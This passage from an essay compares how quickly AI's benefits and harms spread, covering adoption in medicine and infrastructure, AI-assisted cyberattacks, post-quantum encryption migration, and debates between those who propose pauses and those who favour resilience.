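The speed of adoption varies more in office work. Hospitals took up AI note-taking within about two years because it needed almost no outside approval. Adoption is much slower when several organisations have to change together, as American hospitals found when they tried to exchange records.

In medicine, unlimited AI thinking would mainly shorten discovery. The length of trials would still depend on the disease. Trials took under a year for the Covid-19 vaccines, but they take eight years or more for many drugs that prevent slow diseases. Amodei's one-year trial is plausible only for a drug with a very large effect. Better surrogate endpoints could narrow this range, but researchers would first have to prove that they work. Approved drugs then need funding before they reach patients, and the last patients can wait decades,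 as with polio vaccines.

Infrastructure depends least on thinking. Amodei's figure of one or two years to build a data centre is near the fast end of the range for large projects, and Novo Nordisk's new filling plant was due to take three to five. Widespread change also has to wait for old equipment to wear out, as it did with electricity. If a country replaces 3% of its factories and power stations each year, replacing half takes about 17 years. Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. Capable robots could speed up construction, but a bridge would still need a site, a permit and concrete that takes weeks to harden.

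### Harms that need no permission

Nearly all of these gates delay benefits. A criminal who uses AI to break into a computer needs no licence or insurer's approval, while its defenders have to write, test and install a fix. In October 2026 news of a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, leaked a day before the fix was available. In *AI #191*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it probably the worst day in cybersecurity history so far. The damage may have been smaller than he feared. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK.

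Narayanan told Mounk that bottlenecks stand between AI's abilities and its effects, good or bad. He is right about some harms. A thief who breaks into a bank's system, for example, still has to move the money without being caught. But one skilled group can attack thousands of organisations, each of which has to protect itself. Even if most businesses are slow to adopt AI, its early use by a few people can still harm them.

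Encryption is a harder case because the defence is a technology that also has to spread. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, in December 2026 US security agencies and companies including Amazon, Apple and Google urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, codes meant to withstand quantum computers. AI companies had found weaknesses in existing methods. Every bank, hospital and ministry has to replace its own systems. Replacing the codes later will not protect encrypted files copied today, because whoever copied them can keep them until a way to read them exists.

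Institutions that rely on average diffusion figures can therefore overestimate how long they have. In the contagion model used earlier, a technology reaches 9% of its eventual users after two years and half of them after about six and a half. A school that plans for the typical user has more than six years, but a police force that has to deal with the first few per cent has less than two. Rule-making often takes longer than either period, and the FDA has still not settled its 2022 proposal on ethics boards.

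The order in which AI's harms and benefits arrive could also affect the benefits. If people see several years of AI-enabled break-ins and fraud before AI has helped to cure anyone they know, they may support strict rules for every use of AI, including medical ones.

The people who expect the fastest progress mostly want to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants a pause until companies can control and protect what they build. Amodei has published two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposes legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend resilience instead, meaning a society better able to absorb harm. Faster software repairs and systems whose encryption is easy to replace would help on either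 view, and large organisations need years to put them in place.
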